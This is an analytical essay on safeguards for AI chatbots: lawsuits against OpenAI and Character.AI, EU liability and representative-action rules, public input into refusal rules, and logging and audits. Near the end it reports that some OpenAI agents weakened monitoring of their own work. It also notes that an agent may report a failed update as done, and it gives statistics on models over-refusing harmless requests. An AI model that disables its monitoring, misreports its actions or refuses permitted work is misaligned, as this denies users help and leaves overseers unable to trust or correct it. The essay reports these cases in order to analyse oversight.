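These arguments are mainly about whether OpenAI owes the family compensation. They are less relevant to whether ChatGPT needs the safeguards, and the first could even help the parents. If the chatbot referred Adam to help more than 100 times and then kept talking, referrals alone were not enough, which is a reason for it to end some conversations. The argument about disguised intentions is better for OpenAI, because a user who can get around one filter may get around a stricter one. But OpenAI told CBS News that its safeguards can become "less reliable in long interactions", and that weakness doesn't depend on users disguising their intentions.

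In the wider litigation, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Strict liability, which doesn't require claimants to prove negligence, applies to products. If OpenAI wins this point, the families will have to prove that it was negligent. The Raines could still seek safeguards, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers services.

Whether ChatGPT is a product also affects what evidence the families can use. Californian courts generally don't let claimants use a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence, because that would discourage companies from making them. The state's supreme court has held that this rule doesn't cover strict liability. If ChatGPT is a product, the Raines could cite OpenAI's new parental controls as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

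### A case that could take years

In early 2026 a judge in San Francisco agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers the Raines' suit. In July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers for the families expected at least 50. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years.

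By 1 December 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits before him, and whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central dispute. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes one of the newest suits, brought by Charbel Habib, an engineer from Lebanon, over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. Mathias died 18 months after chatbot companies began facing suits over the deaths of teenagers, and after OpenAI had introduced parental controls. Habib says the family was not worried about ChatGPT, and parents who see no danger have no reason to look for controls that they must switch on themselves.

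Coordination lets one judge hear the arguments about safeguards once for all the families suing in California's courts, but it doesn't bind judges elsewhere. In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over two deaths, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. One court could in theory order OpenAI to alert parents in certain cases while another sets a different threshold for alerting them.

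### What other claimants ask for

The first suits of this kind were against Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide, sued the company in Florida. She asked for filters on harmful content, limits on the use of children's data, and warnings that the app was not suitable for minors. Two families in Texas went further in December 2024 and asked a court to take Character.AI offline until the company fixed the app's defects. Their request resembles the Italian order against ChatGPT, except that a judge would decide when the app was safe enough to return.

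The judge in Garcia's case let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This early ruling didn't decide whether the app was defective. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury heard the case.

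Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his religious delusions during a manic episode. He wants five of the safeguards the Raines sought: automatic endings to conversations, refusals, warnings, marketing disclosures and quarterly audits. He doesn't ask for age checks or parental controls, which would not have helped him. His case usefully broadens a public debate that is mostly about teenagers.

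Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes the state's aims broadly: to make OpenAI comply with the law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, to stop the practices that break it, and to end what the state calls a public nuisance. A judge who agreed would still have to turn these aims into instructions precise enough for OpenAI to follow.

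Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, and of collecting children's data without proper consent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state doesn't have to be a victim to sue, and it has more money than most families. But the attorney general decides which safeguards to pursue and when to settle, and the families can't veto the result.

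### What the companies changed

The table compares the three earliest suits. Those of Florida and Michael Lines are too recent for a useful comparison.

| Suit | What the claimants demanded | What the company then introduced | What a court ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character.AI, October 2024 | Filters, warnings, limits on the use of children's data | Links to a crisis line (October 2024), activity reports for parents (March 2025), a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s (November 2025) | No safeguards; settlement agreed in January 2026 |
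| Texas families v. Character.AI, December 2024 | The app offline until the company fixed it | The 2025 changes above | No safeguards; settlement agreed in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI, August 2025 | The eight safeguards listed earlier | Parental controls (September 2025), software that estimates users' ages (January 2026) | No safeguards known by December 2026 |

The dates don't prove that the suits caused the changes. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it was planning parental controls, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). The company may already have been working on them, or it may have known that the suit and publicity were coming. In September the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, and in October California passed a law on companion chatbots. When Character.AI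 announced its ban for under-18s, it cited news reports and questions from regulators.

The suits probably added to the pressure, since they brought the families' accounts to front pages and legislators. Internal emails could show how much the suits mattered, and the families' lawyers may get to read some of those emails if the cases continue.

OpenAI's changes also fall short of what the Raines demanded. Parents have to find the controls and turn them on, and estimating a user's age is weaker than verifying it. In October 2025 the Raines alleged that the controls did not alert parents when a child discussed suicide, but Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) lists alerts among the changes OpenAI had announced. Both accounts could be partly right, because alerts that depend on linked accounts don't reach parents who haven't linked them.

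OpenAI has been more willing to add features than to let an outsider check them, and it is not known to have accepted quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

A company can also remove a safeguard that it adopted voluntarily. On 14 October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns and would now relax the restrictions in most cases. He said new tools made this safe, and he may have been right. If a court had ordered the restrictions, OpenAI would have had to convince a judge before relaxing them. The Raines' main complaint is that OpenAI had removed an earlier safeguard without having to convince anyone.

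### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has settled the argument about products and services in the claimants' favour. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. The directive covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It can also cover a chatbot launched earlier if the developer substantially modifies it after that date, and courts will have to decide which updates count as substantial.

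A claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. She doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Damage includes death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, property damage and the loss of personal data. Neither a bad credit score nor discrimination counts by itself, so CK could not have used the directive against the company whose credit score led to her being refused a phone contract.

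The rules on evidence may help claimants most. Suppose a hospital's AI triage tool tells the staff that a patient with a heart attack has indigestion, and she suffers lasting damage because treatment comes too late. She can't prove that the tool is defective without the developer's test results. Under the directive, her case would go roughly like this:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her medical records and the triage result.
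2. She asks the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence.
3. The court orders whatever is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read the documents.
4. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the tool was defective.
5. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

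This gives developers a reason to keep good records, since a company that can't produce its test results risks losing the case. The directive also reaches developers outside Europe, because the patient can sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. She generally can't use the directive against the hospital, because it only deployed the tool, but she may have a claim under national negligence law.

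But the directive provides for compensation, not injunctions. If the patient wins, the developer owes her money but may leave the tool unchanged. The pressure to change it depends on the number of claims. A developer facing one €200,000 claim a year won't spend €5 million on a safeguard, but one facing 50 such claims a year probably will.

### Consumer groups that can sue before anyone is hurt

European consumer organisations can ask for an order directly. A 2020 EU directive lets approved non-profit groups bring *representative actions*, lawsuits on behalf of many consumers, against companies that break certain laws. Those laws now include the AI Act. A group can seek compensation or an injunction, and for an injunction it doesn't have to show that any consumer lost money or that the company was careless. Unlike the Raines, it can therefore sue before anyone has been harmed.

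These injunctions are prohibitory in form because they order a company to stop breaking the law, but they can still produce safeguards. For example, the EU's ban on fake intimate images requires general-purpose image generators to have adequate safeguards against such images. If a court orders a company to stop breaking this rule, the company can comply by adding a filter or by withdrawing the generator. The court avoids the difficulty in the brickworks case because it doesn't have to design the filter, though it may later have to decide whether the company's choice is good enough.

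This procedure covers only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. A women's organisation with the right approval could use it to sue over an image generator, but nurses couldn't use it against their scheduling software. The group must also point to a duty that already applies, so it can't demand an audit log merely because one would be useful. Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. The losing side also normally pays the winner's legal costs, so a small organisation could go bankrupt after one defeat.

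### Safeguards for people who are not in court

The Raines sued after their child's death, and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that they want "this to never happen again to anybody else". Their suit could achieve that, but the law also lets them settle, and nobody could fairly blame grieving parents for accepting money to end years of litigation. If they did, their demand for safeguards could be dropped before the court ruled on it.

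The families and companies that settled the Character.AI lawsuits have not published the terms, so other parents can't tell whether Character.AI promised any safeguards, and couldn't enforce them if it did. The two sides could instead ask a judge to turn the agreed safeguards into a public court order and keep only the payment confidential. Suits by attorneys general are more likely to end in a public order, because a state has less reason to keep a victory secret.

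Court-ordered safeguards also affect millions of people who never hear about the case. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when the Raines sued. If 90% were adults and software mistook 1% of those adults for children, 6.3 million adults would have to show a selfie or an identity document to get the adult version back. Some of them, such as a woman who is hiding from a violent partner and using ChatGPT to plan her move, would have good reason to object. If the company kept copies of the documents, a data breach could expose them. A court in a copyright case has already ordered OpenAI to preserve users' chat logs, so a company may have to keep even data it intends to delete.

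Most parents would want to know that their child was suicidal, and alerting them could save the child's life. But some children are in distress because of their parents, and an automatic message home could put a boy who has told only ChatGPT that he is gay in more danger. A judge who orders alerts could let the company contact a school counsellor or a crisis service instead when a child says that home isn't safe.

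Neither the woman nor the boy is a party to the Raines' case. OpenAI may raise their interests in its own defence, but it can't be relied on to represent them because it would also like to avoid paying for the safeguards. Californian judges can let outside organisations file written arguments, so a privacy group could propose an age check that deletes the selfie immediately, and a children's charity could suggest exceptions to the alerts. The judge doesn't have to follow their advice, and the organisations can't appeal if the judge ignores it in the final order.

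## Public input into what models refuse to do

People not involved in a lawsuit could still influence what a chatbot refuses if its developer consulted them before writing the rules. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and several other companies have run or joined exercises that ask members of the public how AI should behave. A few thousand people have taken part, and in every case the companies kept the final decision. In early 2026, sponsors abandoned a California initiative that might have given voters a binding vote on chatbot safeguards that November.

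### How a refusal rule gets into a model

A developer that doesn't want its chatbot to help people write threatening letters to former partners usually starts with a written principle. OpenAI collects its principles in a document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution.

The document changes nothing until the developer trains a model on it. Developers used to rely mainly on paid workers who compared pairs of answers, and they trained the model to produce the kind of answer the workers preferred. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls these choices opaque and argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, applies the principles directly:

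1. The model answers a harmful request, then criticises and rewrites its answer according to one of the principles.
2. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers.
3. The model produces pairs of answers to further requests, and an AI system picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle.
4. The developer uses those choices as rewards in another round of training.

Training makes a refusal likely but not certain, so developers also add filters, separate programs that scan requests and answers and can block them. A business that builds on the model can also adjust its behaviour with its own instructions. A bank might restrict its assistant to questions about banking, while a publisher of crime novels might allow more violent content. OpenAI ranks its platform-wide rules above these instructions, so a business can't switch those rules off.

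| Where the rule sits | Who controls it | Which outsiders have had a say |
|---|---|---|
| Written principles | The developer | Survey participants, as advisers |
| Training | The developer | Paid workers, following the developer's instructions |
| Filters | The developer or deployer | Legislators and regulators, as with the EU's ban on fake intimate images |
| Business settings | The deployer, within the developer's limits | Unions and works councils, where they can bargain |

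The nurses in the hospital example would do best to start with the hospital's settings for the scheduler. If they want it to decline any request for fewer than four nurses on a ward, the hospital can add that to the scheduler's instructions without asking the developer. The hospital could also add a simple check that rejects any schedule with fewer than four, which is safer because a model sometimes ignores an instruction. But if a patient wants a general chatbot to stop giving dangerous medical advice, a hospital can't change that for her, and she has to influence the developer's rules.

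### Anthropic's public constitution

In the first large experiment, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to write and vote on rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers left out anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter was understandable, but it excluded people whom AI may affect even though they know little about it.

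Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant or offensive entries, 275 statements remained.

The researchers chose statements that had support in both of two opinion groups, rather than simply picking the most popular ones. Software sorted the participants into these groups by their votes, and one group was nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group likely to agree with it, multiplied by the share of the second. A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the constitution.

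If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with a statement, it scored 0.72 and just missed the cutoff. If 98% of the larger group and half of the smaller one agreed, it scored only 0.49, even though about 81% of all participants supported it. Because a sizeable minority could keep a statement out, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is only partly fair in describing the process as a kind of majority rule. But this protects only minorities large and united enough to form an opinion group. Blind users, for example, would be scattered across both groups and could be outvoted in each.

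Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the public's top 95 to keep the two constitutions comparable.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test of social stereotypes.

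The public's model and the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused different things. The public's model explained why scientists think the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the other model declined to answer. The public's model also argued against legalising murder instead of refusing to discuss it. But it declined more often to give opinions on political survey questions, perhaps because the participants had asked for impartiality.

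These examples are only suggestive, because the researchers chose some prompts to bring out differences. They had no direct test of whether a model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle. In its own tests, models followed principles about what to avoid better than principles about what to do. If that holds generally, the public's constitution may be harder to train into a model than Anthropic's, because most of the public's principles are about what to do.

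Participants could write their own proposals, which gave them more control over the agenda than voters have in Romer and Rosenthal's model. But the researchers removed statements that a constitution could not put into effect, such as one asking the AI to report illegal activity. For the same reason, they would have removed a demand for an audit log or a human reviewer. People could use the process to shape refusals and tone, but not to demand most of the other safeguards they ask for.

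Anthropic kept its own constitution for Claude instead of adopting the public's, but later added one principle on disability from the exercise.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to requests, rather than writing rules, and explained their choices. A third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant saw 5 to 20 requests on subjects where people reasonably disagree, with four answers to each. Three answers represented different views of how a model should respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

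OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, random guessing would have scored 50%, so 80% is good but leaves plenty of disagreement. The figure may also overstate how well the Spec matches people's views, because the reasoning model's earlier training included data on human preferences and may have led it to agree with people regardless of the Spec.

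Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Refusals matter most to users on these subjects, and the 80% average is a poor measure of agreement on them.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes herself. She noticed that participants wanted the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but no researcher could read the views of a million people this way.

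OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decision. They adopted some proposals for the next version of the Model Spec, deferred others and declined the rest. Two notable proposals that OpenAI did not adopt would have allowed erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular audiences. The reviewers worried about risks that participants could not see in a single conversation, such as mass political manipulation.

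That is a reasonable objection to tailored propaganda. One message to one voter looks harmless, and someone ranking four answers to a single request has no reason to think about ten million messages. OpenAI acknowledged that participants judged each case in isolation, for example by considering erotica without considering children's safety. It also never asked them whether they supported the rules it inferred from their rankings, even though someone who preferred a blunt answer about astrology may just have liked that it was short.

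OpenAI warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy of instructions. The public therefore has the least influence over the platform rules, which no business or user can override. Yet these are the rules people most need a say in, because they can't change them by asking the chatbot to behave differently, as they often can with defaults.

Seven weeks after the study appeared, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults after all. OpenAI decided when and on what terms to make this change, though the participants who wanted it might regard it as a success.

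### Deliberative polls on AI agents

A *deliberative poll* tries to find out what people would think if they knew more. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, and survey them again after they have discussed it in small groups and questioned experts. Participants hear about a rule's drawbacks before they judge it, which addresses one weakness of OpenAI's study.

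Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has used the method for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking travel. According to Tech Policy Press, two earlier forums on chatbots and agents brought together 1,500 people from six countries, who were open to many uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed. The lab then organised what its *People Shaping AI* calls the first industry-wide forum. Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal took part first, and DoorDash and Microsoft joined later. *Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents* (2026) reports that 503 participants from the United States and India discussed high-stakes decisions, privacy and cultural differences.

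Refusals are more complicated for agents because there is a useful option between obeying and refusing. If a customer tells an agent to empty her savings account and send the money to a stranger, the agent can ask her to confirm. A survey that offers only "allow" and "refuse" would miss this option.

For *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* in October 2025, the same lab asked 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado about Colorado's law on automated decisions. Control groups made it easier to tell whether deliberation had changed participants' minds. But the Colorado sample was small enough that its margin of error was about 14 percentage points, so it could show only large differences. Deliberation can inform legislators as well as companies, and legislators can turn its results into binding rules.

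The industry-wide forum had no such power. Stanford presented it as a way for companies to gather public feedback, so each company is free to ignore the participants. The forum could still help, because six companies heard the same answers and a journalist can ask each one what it did in response.

### What the companies promise in their rule documents

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a public reference point that people can use to understand its approach, criticise it and help improve it. OpenAI also promises to invest in more exercises like its 2025 survey. Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on the new constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Neither company has given the public a right to have its comments answered.

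Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page document aims to keep humans in meaningful control of very advanced AI and will guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027. The early release gave critics a few months to object while Microsoft could still make changes by editing the document rather than retraining a model.

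American government agencies have to do more than this when they make regulations. They must publish a proposal, accept comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important objection. Microsoft has no such duty, so if a disability group tells it that a proposed refusal would stop blind users from getting descriptions of medical photographs, it can keep the refusal without replying.

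A company could voluntarily adopt the useful part of that procedure by publishing the main objections and its answers to them. OpenAI did some of this in 2025 when it named proposals it had declined and explained why.

### The California ballot initiative

In California, voters can pass a law themselves if its supporters collect enough signatures to put it on the ballot. A developer would have to obey such a law.

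The campaign began after Governor Newsom vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that might foreseeably, for example, encourage self-harm. He feared that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally stop minors from using such products at all, according to his veto message (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025). Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, proposed a ballot initiative with new bans. OpenAI proposed a rival initiative, which CalMatters (2026) describes as largely reflecting existing law. Each provided that the measure with more "yes" votes would win.

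On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the joint measure would have required companies to:

- use technology to tell children from adults
- give parents controls, and alert them if a child showed signs of self-harm
- prevent chatbots from promoting self-harm, eating disorders or violence to minors
- stop chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with minors
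- submit to independent audits

Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, said the merger would avoid confusing voters. It also meant that voters who would have preferred the stricter proposal could choose only between the merged one and the existing law, as Romer and Rosenthal's residents had to.

Critics objected to OpenAI's role in drafting the measure. EPIC (2026) and other groups argued that it was too narrow, limited families' ability to sue and set a precedent for companies to write their own rules. California makes it hard for legislators to amend a law that voters have passed, unless the initiative allows it, so any mistakes might have lasted for years.

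On 12 February Fairplay (2026) and the youth-led group Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead. In March EPIC's coalition was still asking for a full withdrawal. By July, when legislators were considering a new bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) recorded that both sponsors had halted the effort. Californians never voted on the proposal.

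The initiative still had an effect, as the committee's analysis describes SB 1119 and a parallel bill as building on the initiative's framework. The Senate had passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0, OpenAI supported it, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law, named after Adam Raine, limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Raine's parents had asked a court for similar alerts. Most of the new duties begin in July 2027.

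The version before the committee in June would require companies to take measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious, discouraging the child from confiding in an adult, or flattering the child excessively to keep the conversation going. Rules like these put refusal behaviour into law, so a company can't quietly relax them.

The legislature gave more people a chance to argue about the text than the initiative had. Children's groups asked for stronger terms, and business associations opposed the bill unless legislators made it less burdensome. But some of the bargaining happened late and in private. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that an amendment a few days before the final vote narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. It was unclear whether Altman, who had reportedly tried to lobby Newsom, had anything to do with the change. Legislators also dropped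 a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk to minors, according to the official summary on CalMatters' bill-tracking site.

A ban failed in 2025 and a list of safeguards became law in 2026, which fits the view that safeguards are easier to win than bans. But by 2026 more families had sued, more parents had heard about the dangers, and OpenAI had decided to support legislation, so a narrower ban might have passed that year too.

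### Some people want fewer refusals

In September 2025 OpenAI began moving ChatGPT conversations on sensitive or emotional subjects to a more cautious model, even if a paying user had chosen a different one. Many users complained that OpenAI was treating adults like children and had not told them clearly when it was switching models.

The next month, Altman announced that OpenAI would relax its restrictions, which pleased some of these users and angered others who wanted more safeguards. In the statement *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote the vetoed bill, accused the company of choosing "'usage-maxxing' over safety". The policy affected both groups, and OpenAI could not satisfy both.

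Researchers measure *over-refusal* by giving models harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) found that Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of 250 such requests. *OR-Bench* (2024), which used a much larger set, found that models that rejected more harmful requests also tended to reject more harmless ones. Developers have since reduced over-refusal, and in 2025 Anthropic reported a rate well under 1% for its Claude 4 models. The tests aren't directly comparable, though, because Anthropic's included many ordinary requests, while *XSTest* consists of deliberately tricky ones.

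Even a low rate of wrongful refusals affects many people. If 700 million users each asked one harmless question a week that looked dangerous, a model that wrongly refused one in a thousand would turn away 700,000 people a week. Some of them may need an answer quickly, such as a nurse who asks about the lethal dose of a painkiller so that she can avoid it.

Detecting people at risk is harder still. According to EPIC, OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million users a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. If a filter caught 90% of one million such users and wrongly flagged 1% of the other 699 million, it would correctly flag 900,000 people and wrongly flag about 7 million, nearly eight mistakes for every correct result. A stricter filter would catch more people in danger but wrongly flag millions more who are not.

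Most of those 7 million people would lose very little if the chatbot added a crisis line number to its answer instead of ending the conversation. The two camps may therefore find it easier to agree on a milder response than on how sensitive the filter should be.

### Ways to settle the conflict

A developer could set a fixed minimum set of refusals and let users adjust the rest. OpenAI takes roughly this approach in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), promising users more freedom to customise its models while keeping some guardrails. The minimum is higher for teenagers. O'Leary (2026) writes in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that users the company identifies as under 18 can't switch off the protections in ChatGPT for Teens.

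User settings work well when the person who changes them bears the consequences, and badly when someone else bears the risk. An adult who turns on swearing or erotica mostly affects himself, as long as the age check works. But a man who wants to make a fake nude image of a woman could turn off a setting meant to protect her, so refusing to make such images has to be part of the minimum that users can't change.

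A majority vote is a simple way to set the minimum and is easy to defend in public, but it can fail small groups. If 60% of users voted for chatbots to refuse all questions about assisted dying, a few terminally ill patients would lose a source of information that the other voters will probably never need. Anthropic's two-group scoring would not protect them either, unless they voted alike on so many other questions that they formed a group of their own.

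Experts can judge some things that voters can't, such as whether a recipe for a pathogen would work or how a suicidal teenager is likely to react to a refusal. But they have no special authority on whether adults should be able to read erotica. A developer's own experts work for a company that profits when people keep chatting, and outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or profit decided a close case.

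| Type of request | Who should set the rule | Can users change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making a biological weapon | Experts, under a law | No |
| Sexual images of a real person | Legislators, with an exception if that person consents | No |
| Questions about suicide | Clinicians, after hearing from patients and bereaved families | Partly, for adults |
| Erotica or swearing in fiction | The public, for the default | Yes, for adults |

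Dividing the decisions this way would put fewer of them to a vote and let the public focus on questions where its opinion is worth as much as an expert's. It would also show where current exercises are poorly targeted. OpenAI surveyed people about political and sexual content, on which their views are valuable, but then let its own staff decide. It could commit in advance to adopting any change to its defaults on these topics that a large, well-informed sample supports across opinion groups, unless it publishes a specific safety reason for refusing.

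Any rule will produce some mistakes, because nobody can foresee every request. If a chatbot won't edit a crime novelist's chapter, she needs someone at the company who can look at the chapter and lift the refusal, rather than a new constitution.

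## Logs, audits and outside inspection

An employee reconsidering the novelist's chapter needs to know what the novelist asked, what the chatbot replied, and whether the model or a separate filter blocked the chapter. Without a record, the employee can only repeat the request, perhaps on a newer model that no longer refuses it.

### What a useful log contains

Suppose a nurse wants to know why she has worked four Sundays in a row. The scheduler's log should contain at least these entries.

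| Entry | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:02 | Nobody knows whether the schedule came before or after her request |
| Input | Her request for Sunday off, and the ward's staffing rules | The software may have rejected her request or never received it |
| Output | The draft schedule, with her request marked as rejected | Only the final schedule survives |
| Model version and settings | Version 4.2, minimum rest of 11 hours | A test of today's version may give a different result |
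| Tools used | Read the leave calendar, emailed two agency nurses | The log misses what the software did outside its own screen |
| Human overrides | The ward manager moved her to Sunday at 16:40 | The nurse blames the software for a manager's decision |

The log should also show when a person approved a schedule unchanged. If the ward manager approved 400 schedules in a row, each within five seconds, the nurses have good evidence that nobody is reviewing the schedules.

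Records of tool use matter most for AI agents, because agents act on other systems. An agent may report that it updated the leave calendar when the update failed. A record of each command it sent, and of the calendar's response, would show whether the update succeeded. Keeping the original output matters because a language model can answer the same request differently each time, so rerunning the request doesn't prove what the first answer was.

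A log is also unreliable if the system can edit it or switch it off. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The hospital should therefore keep the log on a separate system, where the scheduler can add entries but can't change or delete them.

The hospital's own staff might still want to remove an embarrassing entry. One protection is to give each entry a *hash*, a short code computed from its contents and from the previous entry's code. If someone alters entry 500, its code changes, and so does the code of every later entry. The hospital could send the latest code to the union every night. The nurses could then detect a change to any earlier entry without having read it. But hashes can't reveal an event that nobody logged, or show that an entry was true.

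### Who may read the logs under the AI Act

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Developers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The EU has postponed these and other requirements, which will now apply to employment software from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

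The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act requires only that logs help people spot risks and monitor how the system performs, so a hospital could comply with a log that omits rejected requests for Sundays off.

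The nurse who wants to read the log has few rights under the Act, even if her scheduler counts as high-risk.

| Reader | Access under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Developer and deployer | The logs under their own control |
| Supervisory authority | The developer's logs, on a reasoned request |
| Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | Documentation they need for their work |
| Workers and their representatives | Notice before the employer starts using the system, but no access to logs |
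| The person a decision affects | In some cases an explanation, but no access to logs |

She may do better under the GDPR, because log entries about her are her personal data. In *Pankki S* (2023), a man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his customer records. The CJEU held that he was entitled to know when and why they had looked. He could learn their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and even then the colleagues' own rights had to be taken into account.

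The nurse can therefore probably get the entries about her own requests, but not those about her colleagues'. She would learn that the software rejected four of her requests, but not whether it rejected everyone else's too. A union or works council that has negotiated access can compare entries across the whole ward.

Six months is also a short time to keep evidence, since OQ's and CK's disputes over their credit scores each lasted years. A person who expects a dispute should ask the company at once to keep her data. Article 18 of the GDPR lets her require this when the company no longer needs the data but she needs it for a legal claim. Few people know about this right, which is close to a power to demand a log, though it covers only data the company has already recorded.

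### Three depths of inspection

A log shows what a system did in real cases. Inspectors may also want to know what it would do in other cases, and why. They can send it requests and study the answers, read the documents and data behind it, or, if they have interpretability access, examine the model's internal workings.

| Depth | What inspectors could do at the hospital | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
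| Querying from outside | Enter invented nurses who differ in one respect and compare their shifts | Behaviour that appears only in cases they didn't try |
| Documents and data | Read the contract, settings, test results and past schedules | Anything nobody wrote down or recorded |
| Interpretability access | Test whether the forecasting model relies on sick-leave records | Much of what happens inside a large model |

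Querying a model is the easiest way to inspect it, since it often takes only an ordinary account, but the results depend on how realistic the requests are. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested which job applicants language models would choose to interview. In simple tests, prompts telling the models to avoid bias were enough to prevent it, so an auditor who used only those tests would have passed the models. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

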